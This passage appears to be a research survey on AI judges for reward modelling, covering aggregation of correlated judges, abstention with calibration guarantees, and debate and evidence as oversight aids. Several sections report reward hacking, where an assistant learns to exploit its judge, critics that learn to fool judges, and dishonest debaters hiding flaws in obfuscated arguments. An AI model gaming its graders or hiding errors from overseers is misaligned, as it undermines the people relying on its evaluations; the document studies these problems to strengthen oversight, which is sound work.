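Judges can agree because they recognize quality or because they share a bias, and some recent methods try to separate the two. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's true quality and hidden influences such as its length. It measures how the scores of 11 to 20 small AI judges vary together, then separates links between particular judges, such as two versions of the same model, from a few hidden factors that affect many judges at once. The method assumes that the strongest of these factors is quality and weights the judges by how closely they follow it.

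This reduced the average scoring error by up to 26.8% compared with majority voting. On votes from Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 58.0%, which is still poor. Dawid-Skene can fail badly when judges share a bias. In two datasets about the safety and helpfulness of answers, it scored about 55%, while a plain majority scored 70%.

The method's weak point is its assumption that quality is the strongest factor the judges share. If the judges all give more weight to length than to correctness, the method will treat length as quality and amplify the bias. The risk is greater on contested cases, where the responses may differ only slightly in quality and an assistant may have learned to exploit its graders' preferences. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor when the assumption is in doubt. Such ratings would also help in choosing between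 the method's two versions, which had accuracies of 54.3% and 69.5% on one preference dataset.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, model the links between judges directly. Their formula for the probability of an answer has a term for each judge's vote and a term for each pair of judges voting the same way. The pair terms can discount an agreement that carries little information or use agreement as evidence in itself. For example, judges' votes might split evenly between "toxic" and "harmless" on average, whichever is true, but nearly all match when a comment is toxic and scatter when it is harmless. Checking whether the judges agree would then identify the toxic comments, even though checking which label got more votes would not.

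With six judges, this method was right 90% of the time on whether a passage answers a question, 79% on toxicity and 68% on whether a summary is accurate. Weighted voting scored 82%, 72% and 61%. The method needs no gold labels, but Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted it to 1,000 to 3,000 examples per task. They compared it only with other ways of combining votes, so it is unclear whether the panel beat its best member.

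These gains count against Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can get around correlated errors. The effective number measures how much an equally weighted average varies, so it doesn't limit what other rules can extract from the pattern of votes. On 29 of Kohli's MNLI items, though, all nine judges gave the same wrong label. A rule that uses only the votes can't distinguish these items from those where all nine correctly gave that label, so it could correct the errors only by making new ones.

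### Mixing people and AI judges

Kish's formula can also show how much a person adds to an AI judge. On the 280 sentences that Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was unsure of, the published accuracies imply a correlation of about 0.10 between a single rater's errors and the AI's. Together they would provide 1.8 effective votes, compared with 1.4 for two AI judges with Kohli's average correlation of 0.391. The difference is partly due to the choice of sentences, because an AI that is nearly guessing makes errors that correlate with little else. Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels of people and AI judges would restore independence. Simple majority voting would work poorly on such a panel, because eight AI judges that share a bias would always outvote one person who doesn't.

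Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, consider how a mixed system should decide whether to ask for another opinion. Suppose a rater has preferred the longer of two answers, and we think there is an 80% chance that this label is right. If other judges approve right labels 90% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time, each independent approval triples the odds that the label is right, and two raise our confidence to 97%. But if all the judges favor long answers and would approve this label 90% of the time even if it were wrong, their approvals carry no information, and our confidence should stay at 80% however many approve.

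Yang and colleagues' system therefore jointly tracks whether the label is right and whether a shared bias is at work. After each verdict, it can accept the label, request another check, obtain a fresh label, send the case for a final ruling or leave it unresolved. They prove that a method that assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label, and they work out when a fresh label would reveal the error but further checks would not.

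The practical gains so far are modest. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, tracking the two possibilities together reduced the combined cost of errors and checking by 4.65% compared with tracking them separately. In a test on factual claims with real AI models, the system made no labeling errors and cost about 3% less than tracking them separately. The guarantee that the system chooses the best action also requires knowing how often each kind of rater approves wrong labels when a bias is present. A developer can learn those rates only from cases where someone has established the right answer by other means.

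## Letting the judge abstain

Even a panel of judges can't reliably decide some cases, and for those no verdict may be better than a doubtful one. In selective judging, the judge states its confidence in each verdict, and the system uses only the verdicts whose confidence reaches a threshold. The judge abstains on the rest. Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining verdicts more accurate but reduces coverage, the share of cases that get a verdict.

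Here are ten invented cases, sorted by the judge's confidence:

| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

| Threshold | Verdicts given | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 70% | 86% |
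| 0.9 | 4 | 40% | 100% |

Raising the confidence threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 removes the wrong verdict at 0.84, but also two right ones. If the judge's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, abstaining would leave accuracy at about 70% at any threshold.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Four right verdicts in a row may be luck, so these ten cases don't show which threshold would work on new ones. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, worked out how to choose a threshold with a guarantee. They selected cases by an AI judge's own confidence, a stand-in for disagreement between reward models. They counted a verdict as right if it matched the answer most human raters preferred.

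The system estimates the judge's confidence by having it imitate five raters. The judge is given five comparisons with one rater's choices and predicts that rater's choice on a new pair. The system repeats this with examples from four other raters and averages the probabilities. If the five imitations give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.7.

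With GPT-4 as the judge on chat answers, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.217 to 0.095. But replacing the raters' choices in the examples with random ones still reduced the gap to 0.113. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on imitating particular people, and may have come just from averaging over several prompts.

The next step is to set the threshold λ so that, for a chosen error limit α,

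$$P(\text{judge matches the human majority}\mid \text{confidence}\ge\lambda)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

Setting the threshold requires a calibration set, here usually 500 cases with human labels. The procedure starts with a very high threshold and lowers it in small steps. At each step it counts the accepted cases and the errors among them, then computes the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with those counts. It stops before this upper bound exceeds α. If α is 10%, a threshold that accepts 22 calibration cases passes only if every verdict is right, and one that accepts 100 passes with at most five errors. Ten errors in 100 would be too many because the sample may, by chance, contain fewer errors than the true rate implies.

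The guarantee holds because the search tests thresholds in order, from high to low. It can choose a threshold whose true error rate is above the limit only if the first such threshold it reaches passes the test, which happens at most 10% of the time. So for at least 90% of the calibration sets a developer might draw, the accepted verdicts will match the human majority with probability at least 1 − α.

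Finally, Jung and colleagues arranged three judges in a chain, starting with the cheap Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. Each later judge gets the cases on which the previous one abstained, and the system abstains if all three do. Each judge has its own threshold and a third of the 10% allowance for failure, so the guarantee holds for the whole chain.

They tested the chain on 1,000 random divisions of each dataset into calibration and test cases.

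| Dataset | Target agreement | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J, a test set for AI judges | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

GPT-4 alone, judging every case, matched the human label on 77.8% of Chatbot Arena cases and 63.2% of those in Auto-J. When the researchers chose GPT-4's threshold simply by keeping the calibration error under the limit, it met the targets in only about half of the runs. (Chatbot Arena and Auto-J have one human label per pair, so the "majority" there is a single person.)

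The two cheaper models gave 82.5% of the accepted Chatbot Arena verdicts, but using five prompts per judge made the chain cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With one prompt per judge, the chain cost about a third less than asking GPT-4, and coverage fell only to 60.9%.

### What the guarantee leaves out

More than a third of the Chatbot Arena cases got no verdict, and the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Jung and colleagues had three to five people judge each of 600 cases. On average, 90.2% of raters sided with the majority on the cases the chain accepted and 81.5% on those it declined. In panels this small, the average would be roughly 69–75% even if raters chose at random, so people were probably close to evenly split on many of the declined cases. On other declined cases, people clearly preferred one answer and could have supplied the missing verdict.

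The declined verdicts still had some value. GPT-4, prompted five times per case, matched 78.5% of all the Chatbot Arena labels, while the chain's accepted verdicts matched 85.8%. If GPT-4 did about as well as the chain on the accepted cases, it matched roughly 66% of the labels on the declined ones.

Whether to discard such verdicts depends on what replaces them. If the reward model's choice stands when the judge abstains, and that choice is right only 55% of the time on those cases, abstaining makes the result worse. The guarantee requires the judge to meet a fixed standard, whereas the optimal routing rule compares the judge with the reward model. In the *JEV-as-a-Judge* study, a 90% standard could have ruled out many of GPT-6's verdicts on the items where Jev was least confident, even though using them improved the results.

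The guarantee also applies only to average accuracy across all accepted cases. Suppose a judge accepts 900 easy cases and gets 95% of them right, and accepts 100 contested cases and gets 60% of them right. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, which meets a 90% target even though it got 40 of the contested cases wrong. A developer who sends the judge only contested cases needs to calibrate on contested cases too, and should expect the judge to abstain much more often.

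*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives some idea of how low coverage can go. This newer method limits the expected error rate among accepted verdicts. For a 10% limit, its rule amounts to requiring nine right verdicts in the calibration set for every wrong one, plus ten more. The guarantee is slightly weaker than Jung's because it holds on average over calibration sets, while Jung's holds for at least 90% of them individually. With four open models as judges, coverage at the 10% limit was 59–98% on RewardBench, 43–58% on Chatbot Arena and 25–54% on MT-Bench. At a 5% limit on MT-Bench, the smallest judge accepted 1.8% of cases and the largest 7.2%. The best current judges are much stronger and would accept more, but none of the benchmarks consists only of contested cases.

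Both methods assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues tested a mild departure by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The chain still met an 85% target in 91.0% of runs, but coverage dropped to 55.4%. The questions and voters in both sets came from the same website. In RLHF, training shifts the answers towards whatever the graders reward, so a threshold calibrated before training may be wrong by the end of it. Badshah and colleagues warn that strategic behavior by the models under evaluation could weaken their guarantee.

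In a retest with newer judges, Jung's method missed its target too often on some data. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, ran the method with a chain ending in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and a target of 85%. It should have met the target in about 90% of runs. It did so on AlpacaEval (90.8%) and Chatbot Arena (90.2%), but met the target in only 73.6% of runs on Reddit summaries and 46.9% on HH-RLHF. Jin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the judges' confidence, because verdicts with higher confidence did not always match people more often. They trained a small network to estimate confidence better, which raised the last two rates to 79.2% and 51.6%.

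This explanation seems incomplete because the proof of the guarantee does not require accuracy to rise steadily with confidence. If accuracy doesn't rise steadily, the search should stop early and lose coverage, but the accepted verdicts should still meet the target. Random variation in the test sets could explain missing a few targets, but hardly half of them. Some part of the calibration or the search must have violated the theorem's assumptions. Developers should therefore check the accepted verdicts against fresh human labels rather than rely on the proof alone.

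### Do AI judges know which cases are doubtful?

Abstention needs a confidence signal that separates right verdicts from wrong ones. A judge that is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain. Badshah and colleagues found something close to this when they asked Llama 3.1 70B to state its confidence on MT-Bench. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was fairly small, at 0.096. But the AUROC, here the chance that a right verdict gets higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.484, no better than guessing. Stated confidence was equally uninformative for all four judges on all three benchmarks.

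The models' internal probabilities were more useful. Badshah and colleagues showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the probability it gave to each answer, which mostly cancels out a preference for the first position. This raised the AUROC to between 0.69 and 0.82. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

Stated confidence may be more reliable in other settings. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge and human raters decided which of two stories was more like a third. When the judge rated its confidence 2 or 3 out of 5, it agreed with people no more often than chance. When both the judge and the rater were very confident, they agreed 97.0% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that two leading models estimated their own accuracy on 200 multiple-choice questions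 better than a human tester did, but newer models were not always better at this than older ones. Answering a question is a different task from judging two answers, so developers still need to test the judge on their own cases.

Predicting when people will disagree is harder. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared how widely a judge spread its probability over the possible verdicts with how widely the human ratings were spread. On 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several human verdicts each, the rank correlations between the two spreads were 0.19 to 0.27 for GPT-4o. Even the highest would explain only about 7% of the variation in the ranks. On HelpSteer2, the correlation for GPT-4o was 0.36 for ratings of correctness, 0.24 for helpfulness and about zero for complexity and verbosity.

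A judge can appear more certain than it is when it writes out its reasoning first. When GPT-4o compared two MT-Bench answers directly, its verdicts had an average standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it explained its reasoning first, this fell to 0.012. After arguing for one answer, the model was nearly certain of it, though it might have argued for the other on another attempt. A system that relies on the final probability would therefore seldom abstain.

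Asking a judge how people would vote predicts human disagreement better than measuring how much its own verdicts vary. Ni and colleagues compared asking a model what share of raters would choose a label with having it predict the most likely label ten times. Asking for the share gave a better correlation in 95% of 120 matched comparisons. But models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers still did worse than ordinary chat models when human votes were closely divided. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports that models classifying emotions can match the usual human label without matching how much people disagree about it.

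Using several AI judges might reveal doubt that a single judge doesn't show. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models labeled texts and disagreed with one another much more on the texts that divided human coders. But agreement among AI judges is weaker evidence on matters of taste. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), five AI judges and three people scored answers in eight Indian languages. On how acceptable the language was, two AI judges' scores correlated at 0.356, almost the same as two people's (0.357), but an AI judge's scores and a person's correlated at only 0.207. On whether an answer met the task's checkable requirements, the correlation between AI judges and people was 0.418, much closer to the 0.474 between two people. A system that abstains only when its AI judges disagree would therefore accept many verdicts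 about language that rest on a standard the AI judges share with one another but not with people.

### Abstaining is different from declaring a tie

A tie is a verdict that neither answer is better, whereas an abstention means that the judge can't tell. A tie can be wrong when checked against a gold label, but an abstention is neither right nor wrong and only lowers coverage. Two similar replies about a running routine may well deserve a tie. A judge that can't follow either of two proofs should abstain, because one proof may be correct and the other broken.

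Selective judging often confuses ties with pairs the judge can't assess. A judge whose only verdicts are A and B will have low confidence in both examples and abstain on both. Badshah and colleagues left out pairs that people had called ties, so their coverage figures don't show how often a judge would abstain on ties. A judge that can declare a tie but can't abstain is likely to make the opposite mistake and call the two proofs equal.

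Some ties occur only because whole-number scores hide a judge's useful preference. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score each RewardBench answer separately from 1 to 9. Its most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs. When they instead averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability GPT-4o gave each, the better answer had the higher average in 72% of those pairs.

AI judges also differ in how readily they declare ties. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers containing advertisements, found that these differences affect both raw and chance-corrected agreement. A separate option for doubt can be informative. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answering questions about court opinions could choose "Unknown/Hard to Say", and they were less certain on questions where the three human annotators agreed less. Offering a judge both "equally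 good" and "can't tell" would separate ties from doubt, although the judge may not always choose correctly between them.

### What to do with the abstained cases

Dropping the cases where human raters disagree is the simplest choice, and researchers often do it when measuring accuracy. Wang and colleagues scored their judges on the 1,132 of 1,814 MT-Bench comparisons where the human raters were unanimous. This gives clean gold labels but doesn't measure accuracy on the rest. It would also leave little data in some datasets. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each conversation turn, and they all agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. The AI judge's performance was strongly related to how much people agreed, so keeping only that quarter would make the judge look much better than it is.

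Reporting coverage, the share of cases a judge accepts, alongside accuracy makes the results less misleading, because accuracy on the accepted cases establishes little about accuracy on all of them. In the Chatbot Arena test, the chain accepted 63.2% of cases and matched people on 85.8% of those. If it had answered the rest, its overall agreement would have been between 54%, if it got them all wrong, and 91%, if it got them all right.

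Dropping the cases where the judge abstains from the training data changes what the reward model learns. Suppose people prefer the longer of two answers in 60 of 100 pairs. The judge is confident about only 50 of the pairs, and the longer answer wins 45 of those. A reward model trained on all 100 pairs would learn a margin of about 0.4 in favor of length, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 60% chance of winning. Trained on only the 50 accepted pairs, it would learn a margin of about 2.2, or a 90% chance. It would then overvalue length even if every retained label were correct. It would also have no labels from the contested cases, so its predictions on them would probably remain uncertain.

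Giving both answers equal reward keeps the case in the data and pulls the margin between their scores towards zero. This is right for near-ties, and it may be acceptable when opinion is evenly divided. It does harm when one answer is better and the judge failed to see why, because the reward model then learns to score a sound proof and a broken one equally. Training could also favor obscure answers, since an answer that would lose if the judge understood it can tie by being hard to check. Even without rewards for abstentions, Wen and colleagues' programming model wrote tangled code that people struggled to check.

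A developer can instead record the split. If six of ten raters prefer answer A, the label becomes 60% rather than a win for A, and a distributional reward model can learn from the votes directly. This preserves minority preferences, but it also keeps careless votes and treats a factual mistake made by four raters as a difference in taste. It also requires several human votes per case. Using the spread of an AI judge's verdicts would be cheaper, but it is a poor substitute because it correlates only weakly with human disagreement.

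Asking an expert makes the most sense when the judge lacks knowledge that the expert has. If the judge abstains because people want different things, the expert's verdict is just one more preference, and it gets too much weight. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) therefore divides a judge's uncertainty into parts to decide which cases experts should label. Even well-chosen expert labels introduce a bias, because hard cases are then judged by different standards from easy ones. If the experts like terse answers, the reward model may learn that answers to difficult questions should be terse. Having the experts also label some of the cases the AI judge decided itself would reveal any difference in standards.

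## Giving the judge a debate or evidence

Some of the cases on which a judge abstains have a right answer, but the judge lacks the knowledge or time to find it. A developer can help the judge with these cases instead of accepting the abstention. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and the judge picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Their proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

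In their example, a person asks where to go on vacation. One AI debater, Alice, recommends Alaska, and the other, Bob, recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater has no reply it expects to change the person's mind. The person only has to judge the point that decides the argument, rather than compare every destination. But a person who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have rejected Bali for a bad reason.

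A debate can greatly reduce how much a judge has to check. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and the judge can test whether a single number is prime but can't count them all. Alice must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. They keep halving the range until, after about 30 rounds, they disagree about one number, which the judge tests. Irving and colleagues proved that perfectly played debates of this kind let a limited judge settle far harder problems than it is thought to be able to check alone. The proof assumes that Bob can always tell which half is wrong.

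### Debates about a text the judge can't see

In most of the early experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. These experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found no benefit from showing people arguments and counter-arguments for two possible answers.

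Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debaters, mostly members of a university debating team, could read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Each debater drafted 16 versions of its argument and used the one a model rated most persuasive.

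| Experiment | Judge alone | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael: human debaters, human judges | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael: GPT-4 debaters, human judges | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan: GPT-4-Turbo debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan: GPT-4-Turbo debaters, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4 debated poorly in the earlier study, often repeating quotations and seldom engaging with its opponent's points. It was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer, which explains why human judges did better with a GPT-4 adviser than with a human one. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

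The best evidence for the claim about lying comes from Khan and colleagues, who found that AI judges became more accurate as both AI debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a lone AI adviser did. Persuasive skill evidently helped the judge only when the adviser had an opponent. Both teams used only questions that were hard for people who had to read the story quickly, and neither analysed disputed questions separately.

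Much of the gain probably came from the quotations, since a judge who can't see a story would benefit from reading the relevant lines. Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge scored 92.5% when it could read the whole text and 76% when it had only a debate. They also warn that without verified quotations, a lying debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct. Debate therefore looks promising when a case depends on material too long for the judge to read. It may help less when a rater compares two chat answers, because the rater can usually see everything the debaters can.

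### Debates in which nothing is hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges with and without information hidden from them, on nine tasks of 128 questions each. Debate beat consultancy throughout. When only the debaters had an article containing the answer, all but the weakest judge did better with a debate than alone, but giving the judge the article worked better still. On mathematics, science and logic questions with nothing hidden, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. A judge that was the same model as the debaters did worse after a debate.

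Consultancy is easy to outperform because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time by design. Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the stronger model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. When that answer was wrong, judges caught the error much more often if a second model argued against it. When the answer was right, judges did somewhat worse with the second model than with the adviser alone. The researchers didn't analyse difficult or disputed questions separately, but a judge checking a reward model faces the same trade-off, because an opponent helps the judge reject wrong verdicts but also leads it to reject some right ones.

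*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) shows more precisely when a critic is useful. One model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker judge that could see the whole problem decided whether the answer was correct. The judge's score was F1, averaged over correct and incorrect answers. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five model combinations and made no clear difference for the other two.

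In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic. One of these judges, GPT-OSS-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Elasky and colleagues used some of the hardest problems they could find but didn't analyse contested ones separately. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the finding fits the logic of routing, since a critic, like a judge, is worth using only if it is better on the cases it is given. Further rounds of argument added nothing to the critic's first statement.

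People may respond to debates differently from AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and asked them about little-known scientific and technological topics. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no text hidden from the participants, though they presumably knew much more about the topics. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

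The evidence for debate is weaker than the 16-point rise suggests. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% could differ by chance. The debate group also started below 50%, so random changes of answer would have raised its accuracy too. Even if debate caused the rise, a judge who is right 58% of the time when choosing between two options is not very reliable.

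Combining several judges helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Keeping only answers given with at least 85% confidence also raised accuracy, from 61.3% to 75.0%, but left only 27.6% of the answers. Khan and colleagues' judges, who could not see the stories being debated but could see verified quotations from them, had reached 94% accuracy while keeping 65% of their answers.

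AI judges gained much less from debate in the same study. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's also fell, from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. A developer would need to test whether debates help a particular judge before using them.

The one test specifically on disputed questions, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), reports that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. With debate, AI judges instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

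A judge's initial confidence may matter more than whether the public disputes the question. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models tried to persuade people of true and false answers. True and false arguments were equally persuasive to people who began with little confidence, and false arguments were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. One-sided AI advice is therefore especially risky in contested cases, which will often leave a judge with little confidence. Adding an opponent could reduce the risk, but Carro and colleagues found only a slight and statistically unclear tendency for less confident judges to gain more from debate.

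None of these studies selected cases on which reward models disagree or compared the judge with a reward model. They show whether debate improves a judge, but they don't show whether the improved judge should replace the reward model.

### Training with a critic

Debate may be more valuable during training, when an assistant is learning to exploit its judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which shares many authors with the nine-task study, tested this on mathematics problems. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to solve them, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided which solutions to reward. The judge saw each problem and the full solution but not the correct answer. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

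The researchers then trained the same model to also play the critic, rewarding it when the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more, because a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training. The study reports averages over all the problems and doesn't give separate results for those the judge found doubtful.

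The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting each objection to between 50 and 150 words stopped this but left less room for a subtle one. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

### Evidence without a verdict

A simpler way to help judges is to show them what an AI has found and let them draw the conclusion. Jain and colleagues tested this on the 280 sentences that their fact-checker was unsure of, the closest any of these experiments came to contested cases. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, one saw a short debate, and eight saw different parts of the fact-checker's output: its search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning, verdict and confidence.

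Only search results combined with quotations clearly helped. Single raters with this evidence were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unaided raters in the paper's main comparison. The paper's other figures imply the unaided rate of 67.3% reported earlier, which would make the gain six points instead of four. So a fact-checker can find useful evidence even when its own conclusions are worse than a person's, as they were on these sentences.

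Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences the AI had got right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. But on the sentences it had got wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. This is over-reliance, or trusting advice in cases where one would have done better without it. Raters who saw only the evidence gained less when the AI was right, scoring 79.3%, but did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

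Over-reliance does more harm on contested cases because the AI is wrong more often there. A gain of about 15 points on the 60.5% of sentences the AI got right adds nine points to overall accuracy, but a loss of about 22 points on the rest would cancel it. On easy sentences, where the AI is nearly always right, raters could follow its verdicts and do well. A developer who tested assistance on a typical mix of cases might therefore choose a form of assistance that misleads raters on the contested cases they are sent.

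Verdicts did help the experts in Huang and colleagues' study, who were checking reports in their own fields and may have been better at spotting bad reasons.

Debate did significantly worse than evidence in Jain and colleagues' test. Raters saw two complete sets of output, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. They did about as well as unaided raters both when the AI's own verdict was right and when it was wrong, so they may have ignored the debate. This was not a strong test of debate, because there was only one round, nobody had trained the model to argue both sides, and raters had twice as much to read as in the next longest version. Still, a debate had less to offer these raters because, unlike the judges who couldn't see the stories, they could look up the facts themselves.

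To test how evidence affected the whole system's accuracy, the researchers collected more ratings per sentence and took majority votes. With evidence, the majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Replacing the AI's verdicts on those sentences with the majority's raised accuracy over all 1,918 sentences to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% using unaided raters.

Practice probably explains part of that two-point improvement. The unaided ratings came from the first round, while many of the raters who saw evidence may have taken part before. In the last round, when the pool of raters had more experience, the system reached 90.3% with unaided raters. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Practised raters may have learned to find the evidence themselves, so the AI mainly added its mistaken conclusions.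 A developer would need to retest the assistance as raters improve.

### Flaws hidden in long arguments

Better debaters could make debate less reliable if they learn to hide their errors. In the prime number example, suppose Bob knows that Alice's total is wrong but can't tell which half contains the error. He has to guess, and he loses if he challenges a half that she counted correctly. If there is only one error, his chance of guessing right 30 times in a row is about one in a billion.

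In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard ones, so that its opponent knows there is a flaw somewhere but can't find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that the problem arose without prompting in earlier experiments. It matters for contested cases because an assistant trained to win approval may already produce work that is hard to check, like the tangled programs in Wen and colleagues' study.

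An earlier protocol avoided the problem by making debaters write out every step, which lost the brevity that made debate attractive. In the newer one, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick a probability she says is wrong and state whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither of them can locate the flaw, Alice can't show that Bob's doubts are unreasonable, and Bob wins.

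If the debate is about a large change to a computer program, the older rules would require Bob to find the bug. Under the new rules, he can assign low probabilities to the parts where bugs are likely, and Alice needs to supply enough tests to make the whole change credible even if he doubts any one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice while using about as much computation as she does.

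However, some correct arguments lose under this protocol. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, all of them necessary, and Bob gives each a 95% chance of being right. If the chances are independent, the whole proof has only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰), even though every step may be correct. The protocol guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if she can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in these probabilities. So in a contested case, a judge using this protocol would sometimes reject the better answer because nobody could find a stable argument for it.

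These results are about idealised debaters, and they don't show how well people or current AI judges would do. The first version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three of the authors found and corrected the mistake.

### Why neither settles a difference of taste

Debate and evidence both work by correcting the judge's mistakes or supplying facts the judge doesn't know. In the necklace example from *Diverging Preferences*, the two debaters could honestly praise different things, one the longer answer's detail and the other the shorter answer's brevity. No quotation or search result would refute either debater, so the verdict would depend on the judge's own taste or on which debater was more persuasive.

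*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving equations with choosing a restaurant or an immigration policy, where a compelling lie may win through misleading arguments. Michael and colleagues describe a related danger when the answer depends on the judge's own goals. Debaters need to learn those goals, but they could also persuade the judge to see the question in a way that goes against the judge's interests.

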